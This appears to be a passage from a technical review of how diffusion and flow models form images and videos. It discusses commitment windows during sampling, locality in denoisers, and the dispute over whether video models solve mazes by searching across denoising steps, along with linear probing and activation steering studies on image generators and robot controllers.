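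The usual way to locate this window is a re-noising experiment. A researcher takes a finished image, adds noise up to some level t, runs the sampler back to t = 0, and checks whether the new image belongs to the same class as the original. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakdown of Local Denoising as Semantic Speciation*, work out what a perfect random sampler would do. If the noisy image leaves each class i with probability p_i, then the original and the new image belong to the same class with probability

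p_1² + p_2² + p_3² + …

For the object on the left or right, the average of this quantity over noisy images is 53% at t = 0.8, 78% at t = 0.5 and nearly 100% at t = 0.2. Guessing would give 50%. If the two images differ in 10,000 pixels instead of one, each by the same amount, the same rise happens between t = 0.998 and t = 0.96. So the data alone can produce an abrupt commitment. Liu, Zhang and colleagues prove that in some simple distributions the window shrinks to a single moment as images get larger. More generally, the window shrinks like this only if the classes move apart faster than the variation within each class grows.

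In *Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment on two diffusion transformers. In DiT-XL, which generates pictures from a class label, the class began to change abruptly when they added noise up to about t = 0.5. In Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, this happened only very close to t = 1.

They also measured how much the label or prompt changes the network's prediction at each noise level. For Stable Diffusion 3, this effect was again greatest near t = 1. But for DiT-XL it was greatest near t = 0.2, which a run reaches well after t = 0.5. Zhang, Hu and colleagues interpret the mismatch as inefficiency, because the model relies on the label at noise levels where it doesn't need to. Whether or not that is right, the two methods can place the window at different times, because one measures what survives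 in the finished picture and the other measures a single prediction.

In another test, Zhang, Hu and colleagues restricted the networks' attention so that each image patch could use information only from nearby patches and from the label or prompt. This changed the predictions most at about the same noise levels where the label or prompt mattered most.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues also trace this overlap to the data. Stripes in one part of a picture make stripes in another part more likely, because both depend on whether the animal is a zebra. As noise increases, a small region stops revealing the species before the whole picture does. Between those two noise levels, a denoiser that sees only the small region misses information that the rest of the picture still contains. The researchers prove that the period in which local information is insufficient falls within the period in which the class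 is settled, if the class accounts for a fixed share of the dependence between distant regions.

*How Out-of-Equilibrium Phase Transitions can Seed Pattern Formation in Trained Diffusion Models* (Ambrogioni, 2026) reports that in experiments, guidance during the critical window made pictures match the requested class better than guidance at random times.

### When was the outcome decided?

In deterministic sampling, the starting noise fixes the whole picture before the first step. The class can still be decided within a particular window of sampling, because "decided" always implies a comparison with something that could have gone differently, and the two claims involve different comparisons.

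The deterministic run that starts from 0.5 ends with the object on the right, and if nothing interferes, that outcome is fixed at t = 1. Re-noising the finished image to t = 0.5 and using a random sampler from there may well put the object on the left. Pushing the state during the deterministic run and then letting it continue can also move the object to the left, but only if the push carries the state below zero. The push must be just over 0.50 at t = 1, about 0.38 near t = 0.6, and 0.74 at t = 0.2. By this measure, the run is easiest to divert in the middle, even though its outcome without interference is fixed at the start.

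The effect of a push also depends on its direction. In Wang and Vastola's theory, again written for a flow model's path, a push along one pattern changes the amount of that pattern in the finished picture by the size of the push times

s / √((1 − t)²s² + t²)

A push at t = 1 along a broad pattern with a standard deviation of 10 grows tenfold by the end of the run, while the same push along a fine pattern with a standard deviation of 0.1 shrinks to a tenth of its size. A push made in the last steps reaches the picture almost unchanged along either pattern. This is why a disturbance changes the layout if it comes early but only the details if it comes late.

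A random sampler adds small pushes of this kind at every step. With the same network and the same state, the outcome can therefore still be open under a random sampler when it is already settled under a deterministic one. The claim that a model "decided on a cat at step 12" is incomplete without the sampler and the change that could have produced a dog.

### Straight paths and single steps

The ideal velocity also depends on how training pairs noise with images. Ordinary training pairs them at random. To straighten a flow, researchers run a trained model from many starting noises, record the image each one produces, and train a second model on those pairs.

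In the two-position example, the first model sends every positive starting noise to +1 and every negative one to −1. The second model learns from these pairs, and the straight lines between noise and image no longer cross. Each state on a line belongs to only one pair, so the model no longer has to average over several. From a start of 0.5, the original model passes through 0.41, 0.40 and 0.74 at t = 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, while an ideal straightened model passes through 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90. Both end at 1, but the straightened model's x̂0 equals 1 from the first step, so it never shows the double exposure or the sudden "decision".

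Distillation can have a similar effect. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues compared seven models, including a distilled model and a consistency model, a type that can generate in a single step. Both produced pictures much like those that ordinary multi-step models produced from the same noise. Gandikota and Bau's distilled models, which set an image's layout in the first step, also fit this pattern.

So we can't identify a network's mechanism from a trajectory it shares with other networks. Networks can also map the same noise to the same picture without following the same trajectory. A model draws the outline first when it predicts averages over many possible pictures, but a model can generate the picture without doing this. A single-step model may still work from coarse to fine across its layers, or it may do something else, and we can't tell which from its trajectory.

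### Where the network's structure matters

A perfect denoiser for any finite training set would only copy that set, so the data alone cannot explain why diffusion models produce new images. Something must make real networks fall short of this ideal in a useful way. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) proposes two restrictions that come from convolutional layers. Locality means that the prediction for a pixel depends only on a patch of the noisy image around it. Translation equivariance means that the network treats a patch the same way wherever it occurs.

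They then worked out the best possible denoiser under these restrictions. For pixel i, it predicts

x̂0(i) = Σ_p w_p · (central pixel of p)

where the sum runs over every patch p in every training image. The weights w_p add up to one and are proportional to

exp(−‖patch around i − √ᾱ_t · p‖² / (2(1 − ᾱ_t)))

Each pixel's value thus moves towards the values at the centres of the training patches that best match its surroundings. Distant pixels can match patches from different training images, so the result is a mosaic. With only two training images, one all black and one all white, an unrestricted ideal denoiser can generate only those two images. A local one with 3 × 3 patches can generate any black-and-white pattern in which each pixel has the majority colour of the 3 × 3 patch centred on it. The number of such patterns grows exponentially with the size of the image.

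Kamb and Ganguli compared this formula with trained convolutional networks, starting both from the same noise. They took only the patch size at each noise level from the networks, and this size shrinks over the run. On four collections of small images, the formula accounted for about 90% or more of the variation in a typical picture's pixels. It also reproduced mistakes such as trousers with three legs. Late in the run, when the patches are less than about five pixels wide, one part of the picture can turn into a leg regardless of how many legs there are elsewhere.

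The fit was weaker for a U-Net with attention layers, which let distant positions exchange information. The formula accounted for 77% of the variation in a typical picture from this network, compared with 48% for the unrestricted ideal denoiser. The network often produced a coherent object where the formula gave only a related mosaic. Kamb and Ganguli do not explain the role of attention.

Every operation in their formula is explicit, so the formula fits their description of the theory as "completely mechanistically interpretable". But the formula compares each patch with the entire training set, which a trained network can't access when it generates. The network must get nearly the same result through its weights, and the theory doesn't explain how. The theory derives the outputs from the training images and two constraints, whereas Wang and Vastola's uses only the images' average and covariance.

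Researchers dispute whether locality comes from the architecture. In *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue that it comes from the images, because nearby pixels in photographs are strongly correlated and distant ones mostly are not. The Wiener filter, the best linear denoiser, has no built-in preference for nearby pixels, yet it relies on them in much the same way as deep networks do. The researchers also found that networks' predictions depended on distant pixels in centred photographs of faces, where the eyes always occupy similar positions, for example from one eye to the other. They then made imperceptible changes to the pixel statistics of a training set, and networks trained on it learned whatever non-local pattern they had planted.

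This experiment is especially strong evidence because it changed the data. Lukoianov and colleagues also built a denoiser without hand-chosen patches. According to *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (2026), this denoiser averages the training images separately for each pixel, and compares them with the noisy image only at the positions that the Wiener filter marks as relevant. It matched a deep network's predictions better than earlier formulas with hand-designed rules did.

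However, the architecture limits what a network can learn from these correlations. Kamb and Ganguli trained two kinds of convolutional network, a ResNet and a U-Net, on the same 32 × 32 face images. Each of the ResNet's predictions could depend on a region of at most 17 × 17 pixels, while the U-Net could draw on the whole image. The ResNet's faces were less structured. The U-Net's outputs fit better with a version of the formula that matches each patch only with training patches from the same position, which suggests that the U-Net had learned where eyes and mouths belong.

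Near any given image, a denoiser preserves some patterns and suppresses others. Kadkhodaie and colleagues found that the convolutional networks they studied preserved wave-like patterns that run along contours and across smooth areas. These patterns work well for photographs, but networks trained on artificial images still partly preserved them even when other patterns would have been better. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) supports this account of convolutional networks but reports that transformers do not appear to share the bias.

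Architecture also affects the course of training. *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics* (Wang and Pehlevan, 2025) shows that a linear denoiser learns coarse patterns long before fine ones. The time it takes to learn a pattern is roughly inversely proportional to the pattern's variance. A deep network without convolutions followed the same rule, but convolutional U-Nets learned many patterns at nearly the same time.

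Such differences may not show in ordinary runs but can appear when the task changes. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues had CIFAR-10 models fill in missing parts of pictures, using a method that adds a correction at each step based on how the network's output responds to small changes in its input. U-Nets still agreed well with other U-Nets, and transformers with other transformers, but agreement between the two groups dropped noticeably. The researchers suggest that the correction may differ between architectures, or that the task produces states unlike those the networks saw in training.

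## Do video models solve puzzles step by step?

Some video models can solve simple puzzles. Given a picture of a maze and a written instruction, they generate a clip in which a figure walks to the exit. Researchers first proposed that these models reason frame by frame, with each frame building on the one before, and called this Chain-of-Frames. But most of these models denoise all the frames together, so the last frame takes shape at the same time as the first, and at every step each frame can use information from all the others.

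Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Video Reasoning*, argue that the reasoning happens across the denoising steps instead. They propose that the model explores several candidate solutions at once and gradually discards the worse ones, a process they call Chain-of-Steps. This is a claim about how the model computes, but much of the evidence comes from pictures of x̂0, and networks that compute differently can produce the same pictures.

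### Several solutions in one picture

Wang and colleagues mainly studied a version of Wan2.2, an openly available video generator, that was further trained on VBVR, a large collection of puzzle videos. On the benchmark that accompanies VBVR, the original model scores 0.371, the puzzle-trained version 0.685 and humans 0.974.

In a maze, the early pictures of x̂0 showed faint tracks along several routes, and all but one then faded. In other tasks, a robot took an upper and a lower route at once, and a plant moved towards four shelves. Sometimes the candidate solutions overlapped in one place, as when an L-shaped block appeared at every possible angle. Wang and colleagues inspected 200 examples by hand and found several candidates at once in 72% of them. The rest were mostly simpler tasks, in which the prediction went straight to one solution.

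An averaging denoiser would produce the same pictures, like the two ghosts in the two-position example, except that in a video the ghosts also move. If four shelves are equally likely, x̂0 is a clip in which four plants, each at quarter strength, move to four different shelves. The network can produce this clip without comparing the shelves.

Unlike in the two-position example, the starting picture of a maze with only one solution already determines the answer, so an ideal denoiser would show that route alone from the first step. Wrong routes in x̂0 therefore suggest that the network has not yet found the answer. Why they disappear is an open question. Later steps may check them against the maze, or the noise may happen to favour one route, which the denoiser then completes whether or not it is right.

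Wang and colleagues reply that these candidates are coherent and fit the task, unlike ordinary blur and ghosting, which lack clear meaning. They also counted the distinct candidates that fit the task at each step, and found many more in the puzzle-trained model than in general video models.

However, an average of coherent videos contains coherent ghosts. The extra training could also raise the count without any search. Given a maze, a general video model produces many clips that ignore the task, and the count excludes candidates that don't fit the task. A puzzle-trained model mostly produces attempts at a solution, so its averages contain more attempts. A useful control would be a model trained on mazes in which the figure takes one of several open routes at random. This model would have nothing to solve, but its averages would still contain several ghosts.

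*VBVR-Pro* (2026) shows the same pattern in another puzzle-trained video model and in a model that alternates between text and still pictures, so it isn't specific to video. This evidence also consists only of displays.

### Erasing a step or a frame

Wang and colleagues also intervened on the runs by replacing parts of them with random noise. Replacing the whole state at a single step lowered the benchmark score from 0.685 to below 0.3, while replacing a single frame at every step lowered it much less. They concluded that the reasoning depends on the sequence of steps rather than the sequence of frames.

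But the first treatment destroys far more information than the second. Replacing the whole state erases all progress, so the sampler has to start again with fewer steps left, and the denoiser receives pure noise labelled as a partly finished video. This would also ruin a video with no puzzle in it, such as a clip of waves on a beach. Replacing one frame out of about 100 leaves nearly all of the state intact, and the neighbouring frames contain almost the same picture. Wang and colleagues note this difference in a caption.

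A fairer comparison would erase the same amount of information in both cases. To test for frame-by-frame reasoning, researchers could also erase a block of early frames and measure how much worse the later frames get, then erase late frames and measure the effect on the early ones. If the model works out the solution frame by frame, erasing the early frames should have the larger effect.

Part of the conclusion follows from the design of the model. A model that denoises all frames together never finishes one frame before starting the next, so it can't reason in that order. This doesn't establish that different steps work out different parts of the solution. Wang and colleagues' test of a faster model suggests that a long sequence of steps is not essential. They combined the puzzle training with a distilled version of Wan2.2 that needs 4 steps instead of 50, and the score fell only to 0.605.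 That is still about three-quarters of the way from the original model's score to the puzzle-trained model's. (They added each kind of training at half strength, so weaker puzzle training may explain some of the drop.)

The score also rose with the number of frames, from 0.581 for a version that kept little more than the first and last frames to 0.663 with 17 frames and 0.685 with 33. Wang and colleagues suggest that the frames serve as a scratchpad.

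Frame order can also help when a model is built to use it. In *ViDecide*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained video models to generate a solution one segment at a time, with each segment depending on the finished ones before it, and to stop when the puzzle is solved. This raised the average success rate on multi-step puzzles by 48.2 percentage points compared with denoising all frames together. They argue that within each segment, the model has to infer the next move at high noise, because at low noise the move is already visible in the input. Shifting training towards high noise raised the success rate by 37.0 points. These results show what helps a model learn puzzles, but not how a model that denoises all frames together arrives at its answers.

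### Swapping layers and averaging activations

In one experiment, Wang and colleagues used a form of activation patching on the denoiser. They paired runs on a blank background in which the model had to pick out different objects, such as a cat in one run and a bicycle in the other. At the first denoising step, they replaced one layer's activations with those from the other run and checked whether the model picked out the other object. They tested ten pairs of objects with five starting noises each. Swaps in the middle layers, roughly 15 to 35 out of 40, reversed the choice most often.

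This is causal evidence that the middle layers help determine which object the model picks out. But picking out a cat is much simpler than solving a maze, and the experiment doesn't test whether these layers compare or reject routes.

Wang and colleagues then used the middle layers to improve the model. They started three runs from different noises and averaged their activations in layers 20 to 29 during the first step. The benchmark score rose from 0.685 to 0.716. Averaging in layers 0 to 9 gave only 0.688, and in all layers 0.690. They interpret the gain as a sign that the model keeps more candidate solutions for longer.

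Averaging could help even if the model isn't searching, though, because it cancels some of what is specific to each starting noise and leaves more of what comes from the puzzle. The gain is also unstable. It was larger with four runs (a score of 0.729), but with six the score fell to 0.675, which is lower than without averaging.

Ni, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning via Self-Consistency for Diffusion-based Video Reasoning*, tried the method on a different model, MiniMax-H3. It helped slightly with finding objects (from 48.4% to 51.0%) and marking the region a phrase describes, but success on mazes fell from 59.1% to 51.1%. Taking the most common route from ten finished runs instead raised maze success to 82.2%, so the correct route is often the most common one even when a single run misses it. We would expect this if the starting noise selects from a weighted set of answers, but a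 search that sometimes fails could give the same result.

### Routes that settle early

In *Video Models Reason Early*, Newman, Zhu and Russakovsky (2026) measured when a video model settles on a route. They used Wan2.2 without puzzle training, and mazes in which an elf has to reach a gift without stepping on a frozen lake. They mapped where the elf moved by counting, in each cell of the maze, the pixels that differed from the background over the whole clip. They made a map from x̂0 at each denoising step and compared it with the map from the finished video using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the motion is distributed across the cells in the same way and 0 when the two maps have no motion in the same cells.

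Across 163 mazes of 4 × 4 cells, the average similarity was 0.93 at step 5 of 40 and almost 1 by step 10. HunyuanVideo-1.5 settled within a similar fraction of its 8 steps. Newman and colleagues call this "early plan commitment".

A second route can still be visible when the similarity is 0.93. Suppose the finished route covers six cells, and the early picture also contains a second route through six other cells with 40% as much motion in each. The similarity is then 1/√(1 + 0.4²), or about 0.93. The map also adds up all the frames, so it doesn't show the order in which the elf visits the cells.

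A second experiment supports early commitment more directly. Newman and colleagues took x̂0 at a chosen step, added noise back and finished the run again. The new routes differed from the original by at most 25%, compared with 68% for runs from different starting noises. So the state contains most of what determines the route, even in the first steps.

Step 5 is even earlier in terms of noise than it sounds, because the sampler spends most of its steps at high noise. If u is the share of steps still to run, the noise level on Newman and colleagues' schedule for Wan2.2 is

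t = 5u / (1 + 4u)

This gives t of about 0.97 at step 5 and 0.94 at step 10. In the earlier calculation for two images that differ in 10,000 pixels, the data alone settled the outcome between t = 0.998 and t = 0.96, which is roughly the first seven steps on this schedule. Real routes differ in more complicated ways, but an averaging denoiser could clearly commit this early without planning.

Wang and colleagues place the decisive period later because noise did the most damage around steps 20 to 30 of 50 in their experiments. However, the damage from erasing a state depends partly on how well the remaining steps can rebuild the video, so it can peak long after the route has settled.

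Other results point to early commitment. Ni and colleagues read MiniMax-H3's answers from x̂0 at step 20 of 49 and lost little accuracy. *VBVR-Pro* reports that small random disturbances during sampling often change a video's appearance but not the decision it shows. For ordinary text prompts, *When a Larger Guidance Scale Repairs Text-to-Video Failures* (2026) compares failing and successful prompts step by step. In one model, the difference was largest in the first quarter of the steps and had vanished by the last quarter. The sample had only 47 prompts, and there were exceptions.

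Early pictures also help in choosing which runs to finish. Newman and colleagues wrote a program that scores x̂0 by how close the elf gets to the gift and how much time it spends on lakes. On the smallest mazes, the two best-scoring starts succeeded 90.7% of the time, compared with 40.7% for random selection. On 10 × 10 mazes, the figures were 9.9% and 1.8%.

Their most informative test for the dispute used mazes with a lake between the elf and a nearby gift. The legal detour took only four or five moves, and the model reliably solves other mazes with routes of up to nine moves. Yet only 6% of runs succeeded, and in 55% of the failures the elf went straight through the lake. If later steps reliably ruled out illegal routes, many of these runs should have switched to the detour. However, the test included only four such mazes, and the puzzle-trained model might do better.

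### Changing from one wrong answer to another

Wang and colleagues also describe "aha moments", in which the model starts with a wrong solution and later corrects it. In one example, the first prediction contained the wrong number of cubes and later steps fixed it. He, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *VGI-Bench*, counted how often this happens. They used Wan2.2, the puzzle-trained version that Wang and colleagues studied, HunyuanVideo-1.5 and LTX2.3, with 117 task instances in total. They decoded each run at several of its 40 steps and labelled how the visible solution changed between one checkpoint and the next:

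| Steps compared | Unreadable | Unchanged | Correct to wrong | Wrong to correct | Wrong to a different wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 69.2% | 17.9% | 2.6% | 0.9% | 9.4% |
| 2 and 3 | 41.9% | 49.6% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 7.7% |
| 3 and 4 | 22.2% | 70.1% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 6.8% |
| 4 and 10 | 6.8% | 69.2% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 23.1% |
| 10 and 20 | 0.0% | 75.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 24.8% |
| 20 and 40 | 0.0% | 90.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 9.4% |

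With 117 instances, 0.9% is one case, so the whole table contains two corrections, five changes from a right answer to a wrong one, and 95 changes from one wrong answer to another.

He and colleagues conclude that the answer is largely settled within the first few steps and that later steps refine it. Their figures support this conclusion less well than those of Newman and colleagues, since about a quarter of the answers still changed between steps 10 and 20. Their tasks are more varied than mazes and include sorting objects and untying knots, so early commitment may be weaker outside mazes.

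The rarity of corrections is weak evidence against a search, because these models seldom reach a correct answer. On the full benchmark, the puzzle-trained model completed 11.0% of tasks without any error, compared with 2.3% for Wan2.2 and 1.0% for HunyuanVideo-1.5. He and colleagues acknowledge that a change is therefore much more likely to lead to another wrong answer than to a correct one. Counting how many of the runs that end correctly showed a wrong answer earlier would be more informative.

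The labels also have no category for pictures that show several candidate answers at once. If an early picture shows two faint routes and a later one shows only the correct route, the labeller has to call the early picture unreadable or choose a single answer for it. The analysis therefore tests whether models replace one clear answer with a better one, which is only part of what Chain-of-Steps claims.

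It is also unclear whether the "intermediate denoising products" that He and colleagues decoded were the noisy state or x̂0. They were probably x̂0, because nearly all of the pictures from step 4 were readable, and on a schedule like Newman and colleagues' the state at that step is about 98% noise.

### Telling search from averaging

Chain-of-Steps is right only if two things are true, both of which researchers could check: later steps still test candidates against the puzzle, and this testing leads to better answers than the first predictions contained.

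The second condition is easier to measure. If a denoiser only averages, its early predictions give each route a weight, and the noise then determines which route each run takes. Averaged over many starting noises, the correct route's weight would stay the same from the first step to the last. In the two-position example, x̂0 averages 0 over all runs at every step, which is half left and half right. So if the correct route's average weight is 40% at step 3, about 40% of runs should end on it. If 70% do, the later steps have added information about the maze that the early predictions lacked. To test this, researchers would need to switch guidance off and measure the weights in the latent code rather than in decoded pictures.

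The two corrections and five reversals that He and colleagues reported are a rough version of this measurement. They show no sign of improvement, but seven changes are far too few to rule it out.

To test the first condition, researchers could change the maze during the run. They would choose a step at which x̂0 shows two routes, one open and one blocked by a lake, and from then on give the denoiser a starting picture in which the lake blocks the other route, without editing the state. If later steps still check routes against the maze, more runs should end on the newly opened route. If the state has already determined the route, the figure will walk through the lake. As a control, they could move a lake that blocks neither route.

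The speed of the change would matter too. If the newly blocked route vanishes from the next x̂0, a single run of the denoiser is enough to check it, without a search across steps. Chain-of-Steps predicts a more gradual change, in which each step rules out a little more and passes the result on in the state. To test whether later steps depend on that partial result, one could erase only the traces of the blocked route from the state between steps, then add noise back to the right level.

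## Reading hidden activations with probes and language models

Most of the evidence about mazes comes from the denoiser's outputs. The network's activations may contain more information, but nobody can read them by eye, so researchers train a second model, usually a much smaller one, to predict a chosen property from them.

### How a linear probe works

The simplest such model is a linear probe. Suppose a researcher wants to know which parts of the finished picture will show the main object. They generate a few hundred images and save the activations of one layer at one step of each run. At each position i of the layer's grid, the activations form a vector a_i. The researcher then outlines the main object in each finished image, so that every position has a correct answer, 1 for object and 0 for background. The probe computes a score

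s_i = w · a_i + b

where w contains one weight for each number in a_i, and b is a constant. If a_i is (0.2, −1, 3), w is (0.5, 0, 1) and b is −2, the score is 0.1 + 0 + 3 − 2 = 1.1. A positive score means "object", and an S-shaped function turns 1.1 into a probability of 75%. For a quantity such as depth, the score itself is the estimate. Training adjusts only w and b, not the denoiser, and the researcher then tests the probe on new images.

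A linear probe's weights define a direction in activation space, and its score measures how far an activation lies along that direction. Because the probe can do nothing more complicated, accurate predictions mean that the network has already put the property into an easily readable form. Later layers could read it the same way, since they also begin by taking weighted sums of their inputs.

Training a separate probe for each layer and step shows where and when the property can be read from the activations. The labels describe the finished image, so a probe at an early step predicts what the finished image will show.

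### Depth and objects in Stable Diffusion

Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) set the pattern for this kind of study in image generators with *Beyond Surface Statistics*. They asked whether Stable Diffusion, which learned from images without depth information, represents the geometry of a scene. They looked for two properties: which pixels belong to the main (or "salient") object, and how near each pixel is to the viewer.

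Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 images from different prompts, in 15 steps each. They removed offensive and distorted images, images without depth (such as comic art), and images in which their labelling software found no main object. This left 617 images, 246 for training and 371 for testing. They took the labels from two existing vision models, TRACER, which outlines the main object, and MiDaS, which estimates relative depth. For each property, they trained a separate probe for each of the denoiser's 16 self-attention layers, through which image positions exchange information, at each of the 15 steps, giving 240 probes. In a layer with a 16 × 16 grid, the depth probe has 1,280 weights, and each of its estimates covers 32 × 32 pixels of the picture.

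They scored the saliency predictions with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area that the predicted and labelled objects share, divided by the sum of their areas. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. They scored the depth predictions with root-mean-square error, where lower is better.

| Activations the probe reads | Saliency, step 5 | Saliency, step 15 | Depth error, step 5 | Depth error, step 15 |
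|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoiser | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Image decoder | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Denoiser with random weights (best result) | – | 0.30 | – | 0.95 |

Probes could roughly outline the main object by step 2. At step 5 they could outline it almost as well as at the end, although the decoded state still looked like noise. TRACER found no objects in the decoded early states, and MiDaS failed on them until step 11.

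However, x̂0 often shows a rough outline from the first step, so running TRACER and MiDaS on x̂0 instead of the noisy state would have been a stricter comparison. The denoiser computes x̂0, so any layout visible in x̂0 must be present in some of the denoiser's activations. The probes also show that the activations encode the layout linearly, and that self-attention layers encode it more clearly than most convolutional layers do. They detect depth too, which pixel colours do not give directly.

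### Moving an object by editing activations

To test whether the denoiser uses the information the probes read, Chen and colleagues shifted the outline of the main object in a test image by 90 to 120 pixels both horizontally and vertically. They then restarted the run with the same prompt and starting noise. At each of the first five steps, they gradually adjusted the activations in the self-attention layers of the U-Net's expanding half until the unchanged probe predicted the object at its new position. They let the rest of the run continue normally.

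They repeated this for five new positions per test image. TRACER's outline of the object in the new pictures matched the intended outline with a median Dice coefficient of 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the original pictures. This baseline score is well above zero because the objects are large. A square object 300 pixels wide that moves 105 pixels both horizontally and vertically still covers 42% of its old area. For depth, they edited all 16 layers during the first three steps. The median error was 0.63, compared with 1.02 for the original pictures. In some hand-made examples, they added a second object to the depth map, and a second object appeared in the picture.

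This is good evidence that these activations help determine the layout, but weaker evidence that the probe's particular direction does. Chen and colleagues compared the edited pictures only with the unedited ones. A random edit of the same size, or one guided by a probe trained on shuffled labels, would show how much of the effect depends on what the probe learned. Their optimisation method also rescales each number separately, so the edits were not confined to the probe's direction and may have changed other properties that the activations encode.

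Edits late in the run could not move the object effectively, which fits the earlier finding that late disturbances change only the details.

### What a probe's score can establish

A powerful probe might work out the property itself instead of finding it in the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this using a language model. Alongside a real task, labelling each word's part of speech, they set a control task in which every word in the vocabulary had a randomly chosen label. A probe can solve the control task only by memorising which label belongs to which word. They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

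| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe is no better than the linear one at the real task but far better at memorising, so its score reveals less about the language model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, still presents selectivity as the way to check for this.

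It's less obvious how to build a control task for images. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, notes that control tasks suit properties of single words and are harder to apply more broadly. One option is to pair each image with the depth map of another image. A probe trained on these labels could learn only what scenes have in common, such as the ground at the bottom of the image being close to the camera.

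Chen and colleagues instead used a denoiser with random weights. Its probes scored low, which shows that a linear probe can't easily extract the layout from an arbitrary scrambling of the input, even at the last step, when the input is nearly clean. But a fixed outline in the middle of the picture would be a useful extra baseline, because the main object is often there and the outline might score higher than 0.30.

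Another objection is that the information may be present everywhere. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues proved in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) that a language model's activations contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself, as long as different sentences produce different activations. This is because processing can't add information about the sentence, and it loses none if the activations identify the sentence uniquely.

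The same reasoning applies especially to a deterministic diffusion run, because the prompt and initial noise fix its outcome. A probe that contained a copy of the denoiser and the sampler could predict depth perfectly from those two inputs. Finding that early states "contain" the layout would therefore mean little. It is more informative to measure how easily a simple probe can extract the layout, and whether this is easier from the activations than from the denoiser's input.

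Pimentel and colleagues nevertheless recommend the most accurate probe available, because they want to measure the total information in the activations. They compare this with the information left after a control function removes part of the activations' content. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers a compromise by scoring a probe on how compactly the labels can be sent to someone who already has the activations. A probe that needs a lot of training data or many parameters to reach its accuracy gets a worse score.

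The labels are another source of error. Chen and colleagues trained their probes to reproduce the outputs of TRACER and MiDaS, including any consistent mistakes, and used the same two models to evaluate the edited pictures. Excluding images that TRACER couldn't label probably also made the task easier. Labels from people or from a second vision model would help. Simulated scenes are better still, because the position of every object is known.

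### Readable is not the same as used

A probe can be useful even if the model doesn't use the information it finds. *Diffusion Probe* (2026) trains small convolutional networks to predict the quality of the finished picture from early attention maps in models such as FLUX, a flow transformer. When a word's attention map is spread over several regions or shifts between steps, the picture tends to turn out badly. A user can stop such a run early without knowing what causes the failure.

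A model may not use a property that a probe can read from its activations, which matters when probes are used to explain the model. Belinkov's review describes two reasons for caution. Elazar and colleagues removed properties from a language model's activations by repeatedly training linear probes and deleting the directions they found. Removing a property that probes could read well did not necessarily make the model much worse at its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data in which a property always had the same value, and probes could still learn to read the property even though it was useless for the task.

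Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026), in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, combined probes with interventions to study choices that the prompt leaves open. They gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 prompts such as "a photo of a person", labelled the gender of each generated person with an image classifier, and trained probes to predict it at every layer and step. The probes were more accurate after self-attention layers than after cross-attention layers, where the text enters. To test this, they added a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations, steering half of the batches towards one gender and half towards the other.

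Without steering, the imbalance was equivalent to a split of about 90 to 10. Steering after the cross-attention layers improved this to about 76 to 24, and steering after the self-attention layers of the same blocks to about 56 to 44. Zaleska and colleagues conclude that self-attention is the "true locus" of such decisions.

The steering shows that the directions affect the outcome, but the conclusion about location is weaker, because a property may be easiest to read and change downstream of where the network computes it. Differences in accuracy between layers can also mislead. In Hewitt and Liang's study, one layer had slightly higher accuracy but another had clearly higher selectivity.

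In another test, Zaleska and colleagues steered SDXL's pictures of "the USA president" towards Barack Obama. This worked for 83% of the pictures when they used the 20 layers with the best probes, and for 51% when they used 20 random layers. Steering layers outside the best 20 could therefore also change which president appeared.

The clearest evidence that a model can encode information without using it comes from robots. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) reports that linear probes could identify the instructed object from the activations of several robot controllers, although the controllers often failed to follow the instruction. In one controller, the instruction accounted for 26–28% of the measured contribution to the robot's actions in one simulator, but about 1.7% in another. This measure is based on attention weights, so it is not itself a causal test.

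*Beyond Linear Decodability* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports causal tests of flow models, using robot controllers that generate a video of the expected future together with the robot's movements. One controller, OpenWAM, builds on Wan2.2, the video generator from the maze experiments. When given a new instruction in a scene where training had always required the same action, OpenWAM carried out the instruction 5.1% of the time and the old training task 80.9% of the time.

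Ji and colleagues suggest that two signals compete. Suppose the instruction names object A, but the controller habitually picks up object B. They model the activations at the image patches that show each object as sums:

| Instruction | Activations at A | Activations at B |
|---|---|---|
| "Pick up A" | v_A + I | v_B + P |
| "Pick up B" | v_A | v_B + P + I |

Here v_A and v_B represent appearance, I marks the instructed object, and P marks the habitual one. Subtracting B's activations from A's under each instruction gives two differences, and I is half the gap between them.

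They then added 32 times I to the activations at the instructed object, without retraining the controller. On a set of picking tasks, success rose from 3.8% to 53.0%, and the gripper reached the right object 80.0% of the time, up from 7.0%. Shifting the habit-related part of the activations from B to A had a similar effect, with 50.8% success.

So the instruction signal could influence the robot's behaviour, but the habit usually outweighed it. Whether a model "uses" a signal can depend on the test. Deleting I from the original controller would probably have changed little, because the controller rarely followed instructions anyway, and a researcher might have concluded that the signal was irrelevant. Amplifying it had a large effect, but Ji and colleagues acknowledge that amplifying it this strongly may produce activations unlike those in training. The amplification test shows that later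 layers can respond to the signal, but not how much they rely on it in ordinary runs.

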